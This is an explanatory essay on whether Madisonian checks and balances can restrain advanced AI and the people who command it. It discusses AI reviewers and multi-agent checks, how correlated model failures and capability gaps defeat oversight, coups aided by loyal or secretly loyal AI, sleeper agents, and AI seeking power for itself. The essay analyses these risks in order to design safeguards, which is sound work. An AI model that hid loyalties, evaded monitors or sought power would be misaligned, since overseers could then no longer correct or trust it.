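# The limits of separation of powers and Madisonian checks for advanced AI

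## How Madison's checks work and how they are applied to AI

Separation of powers means that one body makes the law, another carries it out and a third judges cases under it. Checks and balances are the powers that let each body block or correct the others, such as a veto, control of spending or judicial review. The classic American argument for combining the two comes from James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution in 1787 and then defended it in *The Federalist*, the essays he wrote with Alexander Hamilton and John Jay. In 2026 several writers proposed the same design for advanced AI, some to restrain the people who command AI systems and others to restrain the systems themselves. Whether the design can do either depends on what makes a check work, which Madison's essays discuss in some detail.

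### Madison's argument

Opponents of the Constitution objected that it mixed powers it should have kept apart. In *The Federalist 47* (1788), Madison agreed that putting legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands, whether of one person or many, is tyranny, but he denied that this rules out every mixture. Montesquieu, the French theorist who was the standard authority on the point, had taken Britain as his model of a free constitution. The British king could veto laws and appointed the judges, so Montesquieu cannot have meant total separation. Madison read him as saying that a constitution fails when whoever holds the whole power of one department also exercises the whole power of another. Britain passed that test because its king could reject laws but could not make them alone. Madison then reviewed the state constitutions and found that none kept the departments entirely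 apart, not even Maryland's, which declared that they ought to be forever separate.

In *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison argued that some mixing of powers is necessary, because the separation will not last unless each department has some control over the others. Most of the states had relied on written limits for each department, which Madison called "parchment barriers", and he cited two states where they had failed. Virginia's constitution expressly separated the three departments, yet Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, reported that all three powers had ended up with the legislature. Judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their living, so they were unlikely to object, and the legislature could overcome any objection by turning its decision into a statute that bound them. In Pennsylvania, an official council of censors found that the legislature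 had varied judges' salaries, which the constitution required to be fixed, and had often decided cases that belonged to the courts.

Madison's remedy in *The Federalist 51* (1788) is to give the people who run each department both the constitutional means and a personal motive to resist the others. (Hamilton also claimed to have written the essay, but the internal evidence points to Madison.) Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A judge who values being a judge will defend the court's powers, because the office is worth less without them. A Madisonian check works because officeholders have their own interest in resisting encroachment.

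A veto shows how an encroachment can be corrected without anyone being especially public-spirited. New York at the time had a Council of Revision, made up of the governor, the chancellor and the judges of the supreme court. Every bill the legislature passed went to the council, which had ten days to reject it or propose changes. The legislature could override the council with two thirds of each house. Suppose the legislature passed a bill moving a class of lawsuits from the courts to its own committees. The judges would see the bill when it reached the council, and they would have ten days to read it and vote on it. They would have a reason to reject it because it would take away part of their own office. If the council rejected the bill, its sponsors would need two thirds of both houses, and a bill with only a bare majority would die or come back without the offending clause.

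The example depends on five things, and taking away any one of them spoils it.

- Motive: someone must lose by the encroachment and gain by resisting it. The judges on the council qualify because the lawsuits are theirs.
- Means: the resister needs a power that binds. A vote to reject a bill binds, and so does a refusal to fund a project. A complaint does not.
- Information: the resister has to notice. Madison feared the legislature most partly because it could hide an encroachment inside complicated and indirect measures, whereas a grab by the executive or the courts would give itself away.
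- Time: the resister has to act before the encroachment becomes irreversible. Pennsylvania's council of censors catalogued violations only after the laws had passed.
- Independence: the resister must not owe the job or the salary to the party under review. If the legislature can cut the judges' pay, Madison argued, their independence in everything else is only nominal.

Madison explicitly names motive and means, devotes two paragraphs to independence, and mentions information in passing. He does not discuss time in these essays, but a rule such as New York's ten-day limit assumes that ten days is long enough.

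Independence is the easiest of the five to fake. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, gives the example of Facebook's Oversight Board. The company set up the board in 2020 as a kind of supreme court for content decisions and funded it with more than $200 million, but the company decided what the board could review. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board.

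All five requirements assume that the parties are human beings of roughly equal ability and that each needs many other people to get anything done. Madison left this premise unwritten, presumably because nobody in 1788 had reason to question it. He comes closest to stating it when he remarks that, without government, even stronger individuals will submit to a common authority because their own position is uncertain. That is true only where the strong cannot count on beating the weak. Madison did allow for some inequality. He thought judges needed special qualifications, and he thought the legislature naturally stronger than the executive, so he proposed to split the legislature in two and fortify the executive. But these are adjustments between offices, and the people who fill them remain comparable in ability and dependent on others. A legislature that votes to take over the courts' business,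 for example, still needs clerks, sheriffs and jailers to go along with it. Advanced AI could end both the rough equality and the dependence on other people.

### Three ways of applying the design to AI

The best reason to apply Madison's design to AI is that it does not depend on trusting any single party. His remark that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary" applies readily to AI. Nobody can yet verify that a powerful AI system has the aims its developer intended, and the public cannot verify the intentions of a company's chief executive or a president either. An arrangement that stays safe when any one of them proves untrustworthy would be very valuable, even if it were slow and prone to conflict.

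The most conservative application keeps the existing branches and uses them against the people who command AI. A legislature can refuse to fund a surveillance system, and a court can forbid an agency to act on the system's output. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) considers a government that deploys AI in an emergency and keeps it running after the emergency has passed. It suggests sunset clauses that end such deployments automatically, independent boards with the power to revoke authorisation, and mandatory public reports. A sunset clause is a clever device in Madison's terms because it requires the executive to assemble a majority to continue the programme, instead of requiring the legislature to assemble one to stop it.

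A lack of shared information weakens these checks when they are applied to AI. Under an executive order of June 2026, AI companies may voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models. Stanger reports that the benchmarking process for deciding which models are covered is classified, and that the government circulated the framework privately to a handful of companies and will not publish it. The arrangement may help the executive check the companies, but it gives Congress, the courts and the public very little information they could use to check the executive. Madison expected trouble mainly from the legislature. The University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances* notes that this may surprise readers who have since seen the presidency grow.

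*The Digital Gorilla* is mainly about a more ambitious application, in which AI itself joins the balance. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society alongside people, the state and enterprises. They make no claim about consciousness or legal personhood. A system counts as an actor when others must arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. Each of the four actors can hold five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (control of data and of what passes for fact), narrative (influence over how people interpret the facts), authoritative (commands that people accept as legitimate) and physical. The authors then list ways in which each actor can check each of the others. The entries that involve AI look like this in condensed form:

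| Actor | How it can check AI | How AI can check it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Refusing to adopt it, steering it with prompts, union resistance | Manipulating choices, eroding attention, polarising norms |
| State | Legislation, bans, export controls, nationalisation, kill switches | Outpacing regulation, undermining legitimacy through misinformation |
| Enterprises | Ownership, control of training data, throttling capabilities | Automating decisions, manipulating prices, disrupting markets |

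The checks in the right-hand column are strange. Manipulating people's choices is a form of power over them, but it does not block any encroachment or defend the rights of any office. By Madison's standard, the items in this column are dangers to guard against, and calling them checks makes the scheme look more balanced than it is. The middle column is closer to what he meant by checks.

The paper's practical proposals are more convincing than its table. Four mechanisms would operate close to the people affected: impact assessments that let a community veto an AI deployment, competing development by public, private and open-source groups, human override in high-stakes decisions, and sunset clauses on any authority that AI holds. Four more would operate centrally: duties on those who deploy AI to act in the interest of the people affected, oversight bodies with subpoena power, a ban on AI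 in decisions such as criminal sentencing and asylum, and publicly owned AI infrastructure. Most of these supply something on Madison's list. Subpoenas provide information, a local veto gives means to people who already have a motive, and public infrastructure gives the state some independence from the companies it regulates.

Two British cases in the paper suggest how much this matters. In 2020 the government used an algorithm to assign grades to students whose exams it had cancelled. The students had a single visible result to protest against, and a public outcry forced the government to go back to teachers' assessments. A welfare fraud system wrongly flagged around 200,000 legitimate claims, and the claimants had plenty of reason to object but no meaningful way to contest the result. The Department for Work and Pensions paused parts of the system, but its underlying logic stayed in use.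 The paper also warns of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. Its argument is conceptual, and the eight mechanisms have not been tested as a package.

In the remaining application, AI systems or their components check one another. A simple version already exists. *AuthorityLens* (2026) examined what coding agents can do alone, using 599 outcomes that involve some exercise of authority. In two modes of the agent Codex, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes (46.7%) needed the consent of a second party, which is the human user in one mode and a separate AI reviewer in the other. In a third mode, with full access, the agent could bring about all 599 alone. These figures do not measure how often the AI reviewer catches a bad action.

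Mann (2026), in *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers*, makes a related proposal for firms. He objects to a single algorithm that sets its own rules, applies them and decides whether the results are acceptable, and wants organisations to separate those powers.

AgentCity, a design published in April 2026, is the most detailed version. It is meant for large groups of AI agents that belong to different owners and do business with one another on the open internet, where no single person can observe the whole system. The agents legislate by proposing, debating and voting on rules for dividing up a job. Each agent has one vote, and at least 60% must participate. The rules then become smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that run exactly as written. Ordinary deterministic software executes the contracts and freezes an agent whose behaviour departs too far from its normal pattern.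 A panel of at least five humans adjudicates, and it can freeze or unfreeze operations, amend the constitution and order sanctions. Agents cannot change the foundational rules or the voting procedure. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) sets out the same division between agents, software and human judges.

Every agent traces back to a human owner who has put down a deposit and loses some of it when the agent misbehaves. The designers rely on this financial motive rather than expecting every agent to be virtuous. They apply the same reasoning to the judges, who also put down deposits, and calculate that bribing enough of the panel would cost 67–80% of the value of the job at stake. They conclude that bribery would be irrational, but this follows only if the briber cannot gain more than that share. Someone who could capture the job's full value would still profit.

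The designers preregistered a test that puts 200 agents through 200 rounds and 250 tasks. Of the agents, 60% are cooperative, 25% self-interested and 15% adversarial. The test compares four arrangements, with ten runs each: no rules, rules that exist only in the agents' prompts, enforced contracts without financial incentives, and the full system. Halfway through, the designers remove 20 of the most reputable agents, declare one finished piece of work a failure, and add 15 adversarial agents, five of which vote as a bloc. They predicted that the full system would complete more than 80% of its milestones and detect at least 80% of such voting blocs, while the version without rules would complete fewer than 40% of its milestones. In April the main runs were still in progress, and only pilots with five agents had finished, which established that the experiment was feasible.

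Good results would still leave many questions open. A program with fixed decision rules stands in for the human judges and is more consistent than real judges would be. The five colluding agents submit identical rankings, which the designers acknowledge is the easiest kind of collusion to detect. They also assume that the four AI clerks that run the procedures are trustworthy. They concede that the system has no defence left if the human panel is corrupt and most of the agents are adversarial. The design therefore spreads trust across the branches but still needs at least one of them to be honest.

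Independence is harder to secure among AI agents than among judges and legislators, because many agents may run on the same underlying model. If one model both does the work and verifies it, the same flaw can make both fail, which is called correlated failure. Fortune (2026) described simulated societies in which AI agents voted on proposals. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude approved 98% of proposals, and the society that mixed several companies' models had the most disagreement and debate. But societies that ran only on Google's Gemini or only on xAI's Grok reached 55–85% agreement, so a shared model does not guarantee unanimity. Disagreement does not guarantee a useful check either, since the Gemini agents also committed 683 simulated crimes in 15 days, the most of any group.

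## When the party being checked is faster and more capable

Advanced AI could end the rough equality between the parties to a check in two ways. An AI system could finish an action before anyone has time to object, or plan so well that nobody else can tell what to object to. Slowing the system down helps an overseer who only lacks time, but it does little for one who cannot follow the system's reasoning, just as a beginner at chess would lose to a grandmaster even with a week to think about each move.

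### Speed

The framers wanted some difference in speed between the branches. In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Alexander Hamilton argued that a single executive acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" than any group could. In a legislature, he thought haste was "oftener an evil than a benefit", because quarrels between parties promote deliberation and check the majority's excesses. He also favored a single executive because the public can watch one person closely and knows whom to blame, while members of a council can blame one another until nobody can tell who was responsible. The difference in speed was modest, since even a decisive president had to write orders and wait for people to carry them out.

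Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argued in a March 2026 interview with the careers advice group 80,000 Hours that existing checks evolved over centuries "to work at human speeds and human capability levels". She doubts they will still work once a few people command vast AI workforces. She would expect institutions to respond in time if change continued at its usual pace, but she does not find that pace plausible.

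In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) imagines a foreign military AI probing the control systems of the US east coast's power grid at 3:47 a.m. Thirty milliseconds later, an AI at US Cyber Command detects the intrusion and estimates a 99.7% probability that it is reconnaissance for a future attack. Less than a second after that, the system has rejected monitoring and probing back as inadequate and blocking as only temporary, and has chosen to counterattack. It releases malware under protocols that officials approved beforehand. Three minutes after the first probe, the malware has taken the other country's air defences offline, compromised its communications and destabilised its power grid. A Cyber Command officer learns of the operation at 3:51. The president gets a briefing at 7:30, and congressional leaders find out later that day from CNN.

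American law on the use of force works much more slowly. The War Powers Resolution of 1973, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending them. The president must then end the operation within 60 days of that report, unless Congress authorises it, extends the deadline or cannot meet because of an attack on the country. The president has up to 30 more days if the troops need them to withdraw safely.

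Rozenshtein's operation lasts three minutes, so it would be over long before the 48-hour reporting deadline, and the 60-day limit could not stop it. That limit also depends on the introduction of armed forces, and a government lawyer could argue that malware introduces none. A separate provision from December 2023 requires a report on any incident in which US forces take part in an attack, but it also allows 48 hours.

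Congress cannot move much faster even when it tries. Under the expedited procedures set out in the Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution*, the second chamber has three calendar days to vote once a measure reaches its floor. The Resolution has also failed to constrain slower wars. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2015) describes how Representative Tom Campbell forced votes on the 1999 military action in Yugoslavia, which Congress had not authorised, and then sued unsuccessfully to make the president comply.

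Speed does the most damage when nobody can undo the act. A court can halt a faulty benefits algorithm after a year and order the government to repay the claimants, but it cannot recall malware. In Rozenshtein's example, Congress would keep some control over what followed the first three minutes, including a longer war, but it would have had no say in whether to start a war.

In *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (2020), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, described fully autonomous offensive cyber systems as still speculative. Automated defences already existed, because people may be unable to keep pace with an attacker's software. One Pentagon tool inspected three million packets of network data per second. Deeks expected such tools to leave legislatures with after-the-fact checks and to shift influence within the executive from foreign and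 justice ministries to defence ministries. Diplomats and lawyers who might have urged caution would then lose influence along with the legislature.

Secrecy makes the delay worse. Deeks uses the term "double black box" for an AI system whose workings even its designers cannot fully explain, inside a national security programme that the government keeps classified. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews Deeks's book on the subject and gives examples of how this blocks each overseer. Government lawyers struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn how much autonomy a weapon had, or whether AI tools produced an important intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

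Declassifying a system's decisions and explaining them to the people who run it are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the other. Congress can help with the first. It has already required the government to review important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for release, and Patel credits the published opinions with showing the public how some surveillance programmes operate.

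### Remedies for speed

If an operation leaves no time for a decision, one answer is to decide in advance. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could require its own approval before the executive deploys highly capable AI. Deeks wants legislatures to hire technical experts and set limits on cyber autonomy beforehand. In the hypothetical counterattack, the executive gave itself permission in advance. Having Congress write the terms would restore a real check, but narrow terms would leave the system unable to answer an attack that nobody foresaw. Broad terms would avoid that problem but place little limit on the executive. Two decades after the attacks of September 2001, the executive was still relying on Congress's broad authorisation of force for operations on several continents.

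Sunset clauses suit deployments that outlast an emergency. Rozenshtein suggests limiting emergency declarations to 30 or 60 days, but such a limit could do nothing about a strike that ends in three minutes. Renewals also take up legislative time, and a useful defence may lapse during a deadlock. Once renewal is routine, the limit becomes a formality, which is a serious concern in the United States, where more than 40 national emergencies are already in force.

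A mandatory delay would directly address the three-minute strike. Delaying every response would be foolish, because the attacker could continue while the defender waited, but delaying only counterattacks looks more reasonable. Rozenshtein's imaginary system rejects blocking the intruder because a block would be temporary, but even a temporary block might give a person the hour they need to decide. A delay on counterattacks alone would be difficult to apply, though, because the same software may both defend and attack. Deeks mentions a system from a 2016 contest run by DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, that could repair friendly computers while it scanned and attacked an adversary's. A delay would also do little if the executive could waive it by declaring the matter urgent.

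Human sign-off is easy to require, but Rozenshtein warns that it could become rubber-stamping. An officer who sees "99.7%" on a screen and has one minute to respond has no independent basis for refusing. The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Patel points out that it gives no guidance on what is appropriate or who decides. Sign-off is worth having when the person has time, evidence and freedom to say no, which in fast operations requires a delay. Without one, there is a single person to blame, as Hamilton wanted, but that person didn't really make the decision.

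Deeks's book also proposes notifying Congress of certain AI decisions, on the model of the War Powers Resolution. Patel objects that notice rules are designed for separate, identifiable actions, while a system that supports battlefield command may run continuously. Congress would first have to define which of the system's outputs count as decisions, or it would receive too many notices to read or almost none.

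### Strategic capability

An overseer can have plenty of time and full access to the records and still be unable to judge what they show. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that political theory has always assumed this will not happen. He calls this assumption cognitive comparability, meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. The philosopher John Rawls requires that citizens can follow the reasons officials give for using power. Philip Pettit requires that they can recognise arbitrary interference and contest it. Joseph Raz allows people to obey an authority whose reasoning they do not understand, but only if they can assess its track record.

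Rost tests the assumption on a hypothetical arrangement that is about as favourable as possible. A superintelligent system holds one limited public role, such as verifying compliance with a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can override or dissolve the role, and must renew it periodically. He evaluates the arrangement on six dimensions, each of which he first tries out on an existing or historical institution.

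| Dimension | What it requires | Human comparison | Problem with a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for a decision | Courts using a proprietary sentencing algorithm | Citizens cannot follow the reasoning even with full access to it |
| Accountability | Transparency, answerability and sanctions | Central banks | All three weaken together |
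| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | Roman dictators, who had a six-month term limit | The system must accept limits it could overcome |
| Non-domination | People can contest what the authority does | The European Commission | The gap in ability itself creates uncontrolled power |
| Subsidiarity | The authority handles only what lower levels cannot | National parliaments' objections to EU proposals | Good results justify an ever wider mandate |
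| Resilience | Government still functions if the authority fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on a single system |

Rost thinks technical progress might solve the problems of accountability and corrigibility, and better institutional design might solve those of subsidiarity and resilience. He thinks legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory, because nobody has worked out what it means to contest the decisions of a vastly more capable party.

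The central bank is the most useful example for understanding checks. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than legislators do, but the gap is limited. The bank publishes minutes, its officials testify, and politicians choose its leaders. Legislators with staff economists can tell whether inflation is on target and whether the testimony makes sense. These mechanisms are independent enough that a failure in one doesn't have to spread to the others. A bank that publishes very little still has to answer questions, and if its answers are poor, politicians can replace its governor.

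With a superintelligent system in the bank's place, publishing its reasoning achieves nothing if no one can follow it. Testimony fails too, because the committee cannot tell a sound explanation from one that only sounds right. Sanctions hold up best, and Rost calls them the most tractable of the three. But a legislature has to know when to impose a sanction, the system may be able to get around it, and dismissal has no real equivalent for software. The system might also shape the statistics legislators use to judge it. Transparency, answerability and sanctions therefore fail together, because each relies on the overseer's ability to evaluate the system's conduct independently.

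Suppose, for illustration, that three checks each miss 20% of abuses. If they fail independently, all three miss the same abuse only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so eight out of 1,000 abuses escape. If they always fail together, 200 escape.

Partial dependence is nearly as bad. If each check still misses 20% of abuses, but half of those misses come from a shared blind spot, then 10% of abuses are too subtle for any of the three, and each check independently misses one in nine of the rest. In total, 10.1% of abuses get past all three, more than twelve times the 0.8% that would if the checks were independent. A fourth check with the same blind spot would barely help, because it would miss the same 10%.

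Rost's argument is partly true by definition, because he calls an asymmetry radical when it degrades the mechanisms that work for existing institutions. His substantive claim is that these mechanisms degrade together, and it is weakest for sanctions. A legislature can switch off a system without understanding it. It could let the system's authority lapse unless the overseers are positively satisfied, which would not require anyone to detect an abuse. Rost's discussion of subsidiarity suggests how this rule would erode. Legislators who saw good results would keep extending the mandate through votes that each looked sensible.

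The paper is also conceptual and does not measure how any real oversight body performs. Rost considers a single system, though he accepts that several systems with different objectives might check one another, which could help most with resilience and non-domination. He assumes minimal alignment, meaning that the system at least tries to carry out its mandate. His system also holds public authority itself. A president who relies on capable AI is a different case, because legislators can still question and understand a human president, although the president may be unable to explain the AI's advice.

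### Giving every branch capable AI

The obvious response to a gap in capability is to close it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar favours giving legislatures, courts and investigative journalists access to excellent AI so that the executive is not the only one that has it. A committee could then use its own system to examine the executive's plans, and a judge could use one to review an enormous record in an afternoon. This is probably the best remedy available, and it helps with speed as well as strategy.

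Access may still be unequal. Hadshar expects the best models to remain in private or state hands, and she expects rich organisations to use their money to run large numbers of AI workers. Even if two bodies have the same model, one that can run a thousand copies has an advantage over one that can run ten. Large companies and governments also hold far more data. Even a very good model can't analyse a document that the executive refuses to hand over.

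A legislature that used AI as a check would have to trust the developer not to have biased the model and the server operator not to tamper with it. It would also need staff who can recognise bad advice. Testing may not establish that the model can be trusted. Hadshar raises this problem for military procurement, where a supplier that is far ahead may have the only systems powerful enough to vet its products, and those systems are hardly neutral.

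Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, illustrates the danger with an invented company, Apex, that supplies the AI systems of a US government council directing national AI development. Those systems subtly favour Apex. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, economic models generated by the council's AI predict collapse, and the proposal fails. Less advanced AI models cannot detect the bias. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, a legislature, a court and a newspaper that all rely on Apex would miss the same problems, however capable each has become. Buying from a rival developer would reduce the overlap, but if the rival's model is weaker, the overseers give up some capability to gain independence.

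### What applies to present systems

Rozenshtein says that none of his scenarios requires artificial general intelligence. The problems of speed and the double black box don't require it either. Present AI also creates a gap in volume. He cites Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing video, in which 20 people with AI do work that once took 2,000. An oversight committee that still reads everything by hand will fall behind an agency that uses AI this way, even if the committee understands every document it reads.

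Rost's radical asymmetry requires a system that substantially exceeds every human institution across a broad range of governing tasks. Rost considers such a system a future possibility without predicting that anyone will build one. But he thinks large language models already pose a milder version of the problem, because regulators can inspect their outputs but cannot fully trace their reasoning. Better tools for interpreting models might fix that. If the gap in ability widens faster than the tools improve, he expects separate checks to start failing together well before superintelligence arrives. AI capabilities are advancing quickly, so it would be unwise to design checks that assume human experts will keep up.

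While they do, random sampling can handle much of the volume. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an agency's AI makes a million decisions and 5% of them are unlawful. An auditor who examines 100 at random has a 99.4% chance of drawing at least one unlawful decision. Sampling would not help with a single catastrophic act such as the cyber counterattack, and it works only if the auditor recognises an unlawful decision when she sees it. Today she often can, given the records and enough time, but if the system were radically better at strategy, she might read all million decisions without recognising any of the unlawful ones.

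## Obedient AI and AI that seeks power for itself

Madison expected ambition to restrain ambition, which assumes that the ambitious parties are officeholders, and with advanced AI they may not be. Obedient AI does what its commander wants and has no conflicting aims, so any ambition belongs to a human, who may no longer need help from anyone who could refuse. Misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, and because power is useful for almost any goal, the AI itself may need restraining. The remedies for these two problems conflict, because an AI system that never resisted orders would pose little danger of its own but would be an ideal tool for a dictator.

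### Replacing people who can refuse

Even a dictator needs enough soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power without that cooperation. The first is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce openly answers to one leader rather than to the law or an institution. The second is secret loyalty, where an AI system has a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. The third is exclusive access, where a few people control AI that is far better at strategy, persuasion, cyber offence and weapons design than anything their opponents have.

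Exclusive access to AI widens the gap in capability between a leader and everyone else. Singular loyalty weakens checks on the leader even without such a gap, because the other branches still have a motive to resist but lose the means. Suppose a court rules that a president's order is unlawful. The judge still has every reason to defend the ruling, but it binds the president only because marshals, officials and soldiers treat it as binding. If AI systems that answer to the president do those jobs, the court has no way to enforce its ruling.

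Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unlawful order needs ten officers to carry it out and each has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, at least one refuses 89% of the time. Ten copies of one AI model would probably all decide the same way, another case of correlated failure, so the chance that at least one refuses stays close to 20%.

Real officers aren't independent either. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side. A minority can therefore prevail if it convinces everyone else that it has already won. But the new rulers still need people to run the country. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. He argues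 that a regime with sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who stopped cooperating.

Davidson thinks an American president would get very little help from today's military in a coup, because its members are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Robots would not automatically have that loyalty, and he says it might be completely legal under current law to program them to follow the commander in chief.

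Forethought does not expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, since the public and the press would scrutinise military and government systems. But it describes how leaders might still obtain loyal AI. In one scenario, a head of state demands obedient military robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and in the rush nobody decides which takes priority. In another, a popular president replaces civil servants with AI that has minimal legal checks, and the courts allow it.

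These scenarios require AI much more capable than what existed in April 2025, and governments would have to deploy it in important jobs. Democracies could never count on human staff to refuse a leader's orders. Davidson describes how Venezuela's democracy gave way to authoritarian rule with human staff throughout. But AI could cut the number of people a leader has to persuade from many thousands to almost none.

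### Friction inside the executive

Rozenshtein argues that practical obstacles have restrained American presidents more than constitutional ones. He worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, where he learned how hard the federal bureaucracy is to govern. One person cannot follow what nearly 3 million employees in some 400 agencies are doing. Career officials can delay an instruction or read it narrowly, and they may not know what the president wants.

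AI could remove much of this friction. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on a president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts. Agencies would run every memo and recommendation through it. A president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could supply a presidential opinion on issues the president had never thought about, such as wetlands permits or organic labelling. Staff could keep it accurate by occasionally checking a few of its answers with the president. The Department of Government Efficiency tried something much cruder in 2025, when it used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation.

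Friction also protects people from full enforcement of the law. Prosecutors cannot pursue every offence, so they choose which ones to pursue. Rozenshtein argues that Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would overlook minor cases. A system that flagged every visa overstay and automatically started proceedings would enforce the statute exactly but punish far more people than Congress expected.

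Bureaucratic friction is an odd safeguard, though. Unelected officials can obstruct a lawful programme that voters chose as easily as an abuse of power. Rozenshtein himself wants government to use AI, because it could make services faster and less biased. His argument is strongest as a warning that formal checks by courts and legislatures, which are slow, have depended on the executive being slow as well.

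DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, responds in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that Rozenshtein is worried about the wrong direction, and that the president could gain more power from information sent up to a single model in the Oval Office. He sketches a central interface connected to specialised agents, each with its own streams of classified and unclassified data. Most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would still limit surveillance, and the Presidential Records Act might require the White House to keep records of the president's questions and the model's answers. Congress could also make funding conditional on keeping those records, which would be a useful and conventional Madisonian check.

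DiNapoli is right that better information would make a president more powerful, but a well-informed president still needs other people to act. Rozenshtein's version is more dangerous to checks because it reaches the people who carry out orders. The two versions would also reinforce each other, since a president could use a model that gathers information from every agency to see which officials are stalling. If AI agents replaced the Cabinet, a possibility DiNapoli raises, the president would lose advisers who can object in person and resign in public. DiNapoli also warns that a sycophantic model could create an echo chamber at the top of government.

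### Replacing ambition with trained duty

The obvious substitute for a soldier who might refuse an illegal order is an AI system designed to refuse it. In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed law-following AI, which would refuse illegal orders even from the government that runs it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes the idea as one in which developers would train AI systems to be internally motivated to comply with the law.

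An AI that reliably obeys the law could be better than a human soldier at resisting a coup. In Singh's account, soldiers go along with a coup because they think it will succeed and fear being on the losing side. The AI would have no career or family to protect, and it would not need to guess what its colleagues were about to do. But this safeguard relies on trained duty instead of Madison's rival interests, and someone has to decide what that duty is.

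In the US executive branch, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel tells agencies what the law allows. If AI systems treat its opinions as final, the president's own lawyers will define the limits on the president. If the systems treat only court rulings as binding, they will usually act without one, because most orders never come before a judge. If they interpret the law for themselves, a developer's training choices will settle constitutional questions across every agency at once. The most defensible rule is probably that AI should refuse plainly unlawful orders, obey court rulings and leave disputed questions to people.

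Requiring AI to follow the law would not stop a leader who gains power legally. AXRP's interview describes executive coups in which a head of state packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law step by step. Rozenshtein believes that every method he describes for concentrating presidential power fits comfortably within current constitutional doctrine. A law-following system would therefore help carry them out.

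Refusal may also be too weak. Davidson points out that if 10% of AI forces were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during the crisis, the plotter could still win. To prevent this, the 90% would need to decide who the lawful government is and use force based on that decision. A mistaken or misaligned system with that authority would be extremely dangerous, so law-following AI needs to be more trustworthy the closer it comes to being a real check.

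Whether an AI system follows the law depends partly on who trains it and who verifies the result. A president who dismisses a disobedient general has to find another, who may also refuse, but whoever controls an AI system's training can change the loyalty of every copy in one update. Forethought recommends that several independent groups try to make AI systems break their rules, that militaries buy AI from more than one provider, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Under these proposals, people with rival interests would help enforce the AI's duty to follow the law. A legislature that stands to lose power has a good reason to inspect how the executive's AI is trained, but it needs access and competent staff to do so. Without such an inspector, an instruction to follow the law is what Madison called a parchment barrier, a written limit too weak to restrain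 those in power.

### Secret loyalty

A secretly loyal AI serves a person's ambition, as obedient AI does, but conceals its real purpose, as a misaligned system might. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies pose the greatest risk of creating one. A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which might eventually run military equipment. Researchers have already demonstrated AI "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them.

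Rivals would have strong reasons to stop the plot and might have the power to do so, but they would not know about it. The AI system would look neutral, and a legislature might rely on it to review the executive. Buying from several providers would help only if their models were not derived from the same compromised model or built with the same compromised development tools.

Unlike ordinary misalignment, secret loyalty has a human beneficiary, whom investigators can question and courts can punish. Introducing it may also require help from engineers, who could expose it. This is a good reason to keep people involved in training AI even after they are no longer needed. Forethought notes that a coup leader might mistakenly rely on AI that only appears loyal, and then lose power to it.

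### Rivalry between AI systems

If AI seeks power for itself, a Madisonian response is to surround it with rivals. The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* is optimistic that a variety of AI systems could reproduce the checks and balances of the US Constitution. It proposes building on voluntary cooperation, supported by institutions such as property rights, and treats a single power taking over the world as the worst outcome. The AI systems would not have to be benevolent, as long as each had something to lose if another became dominant.

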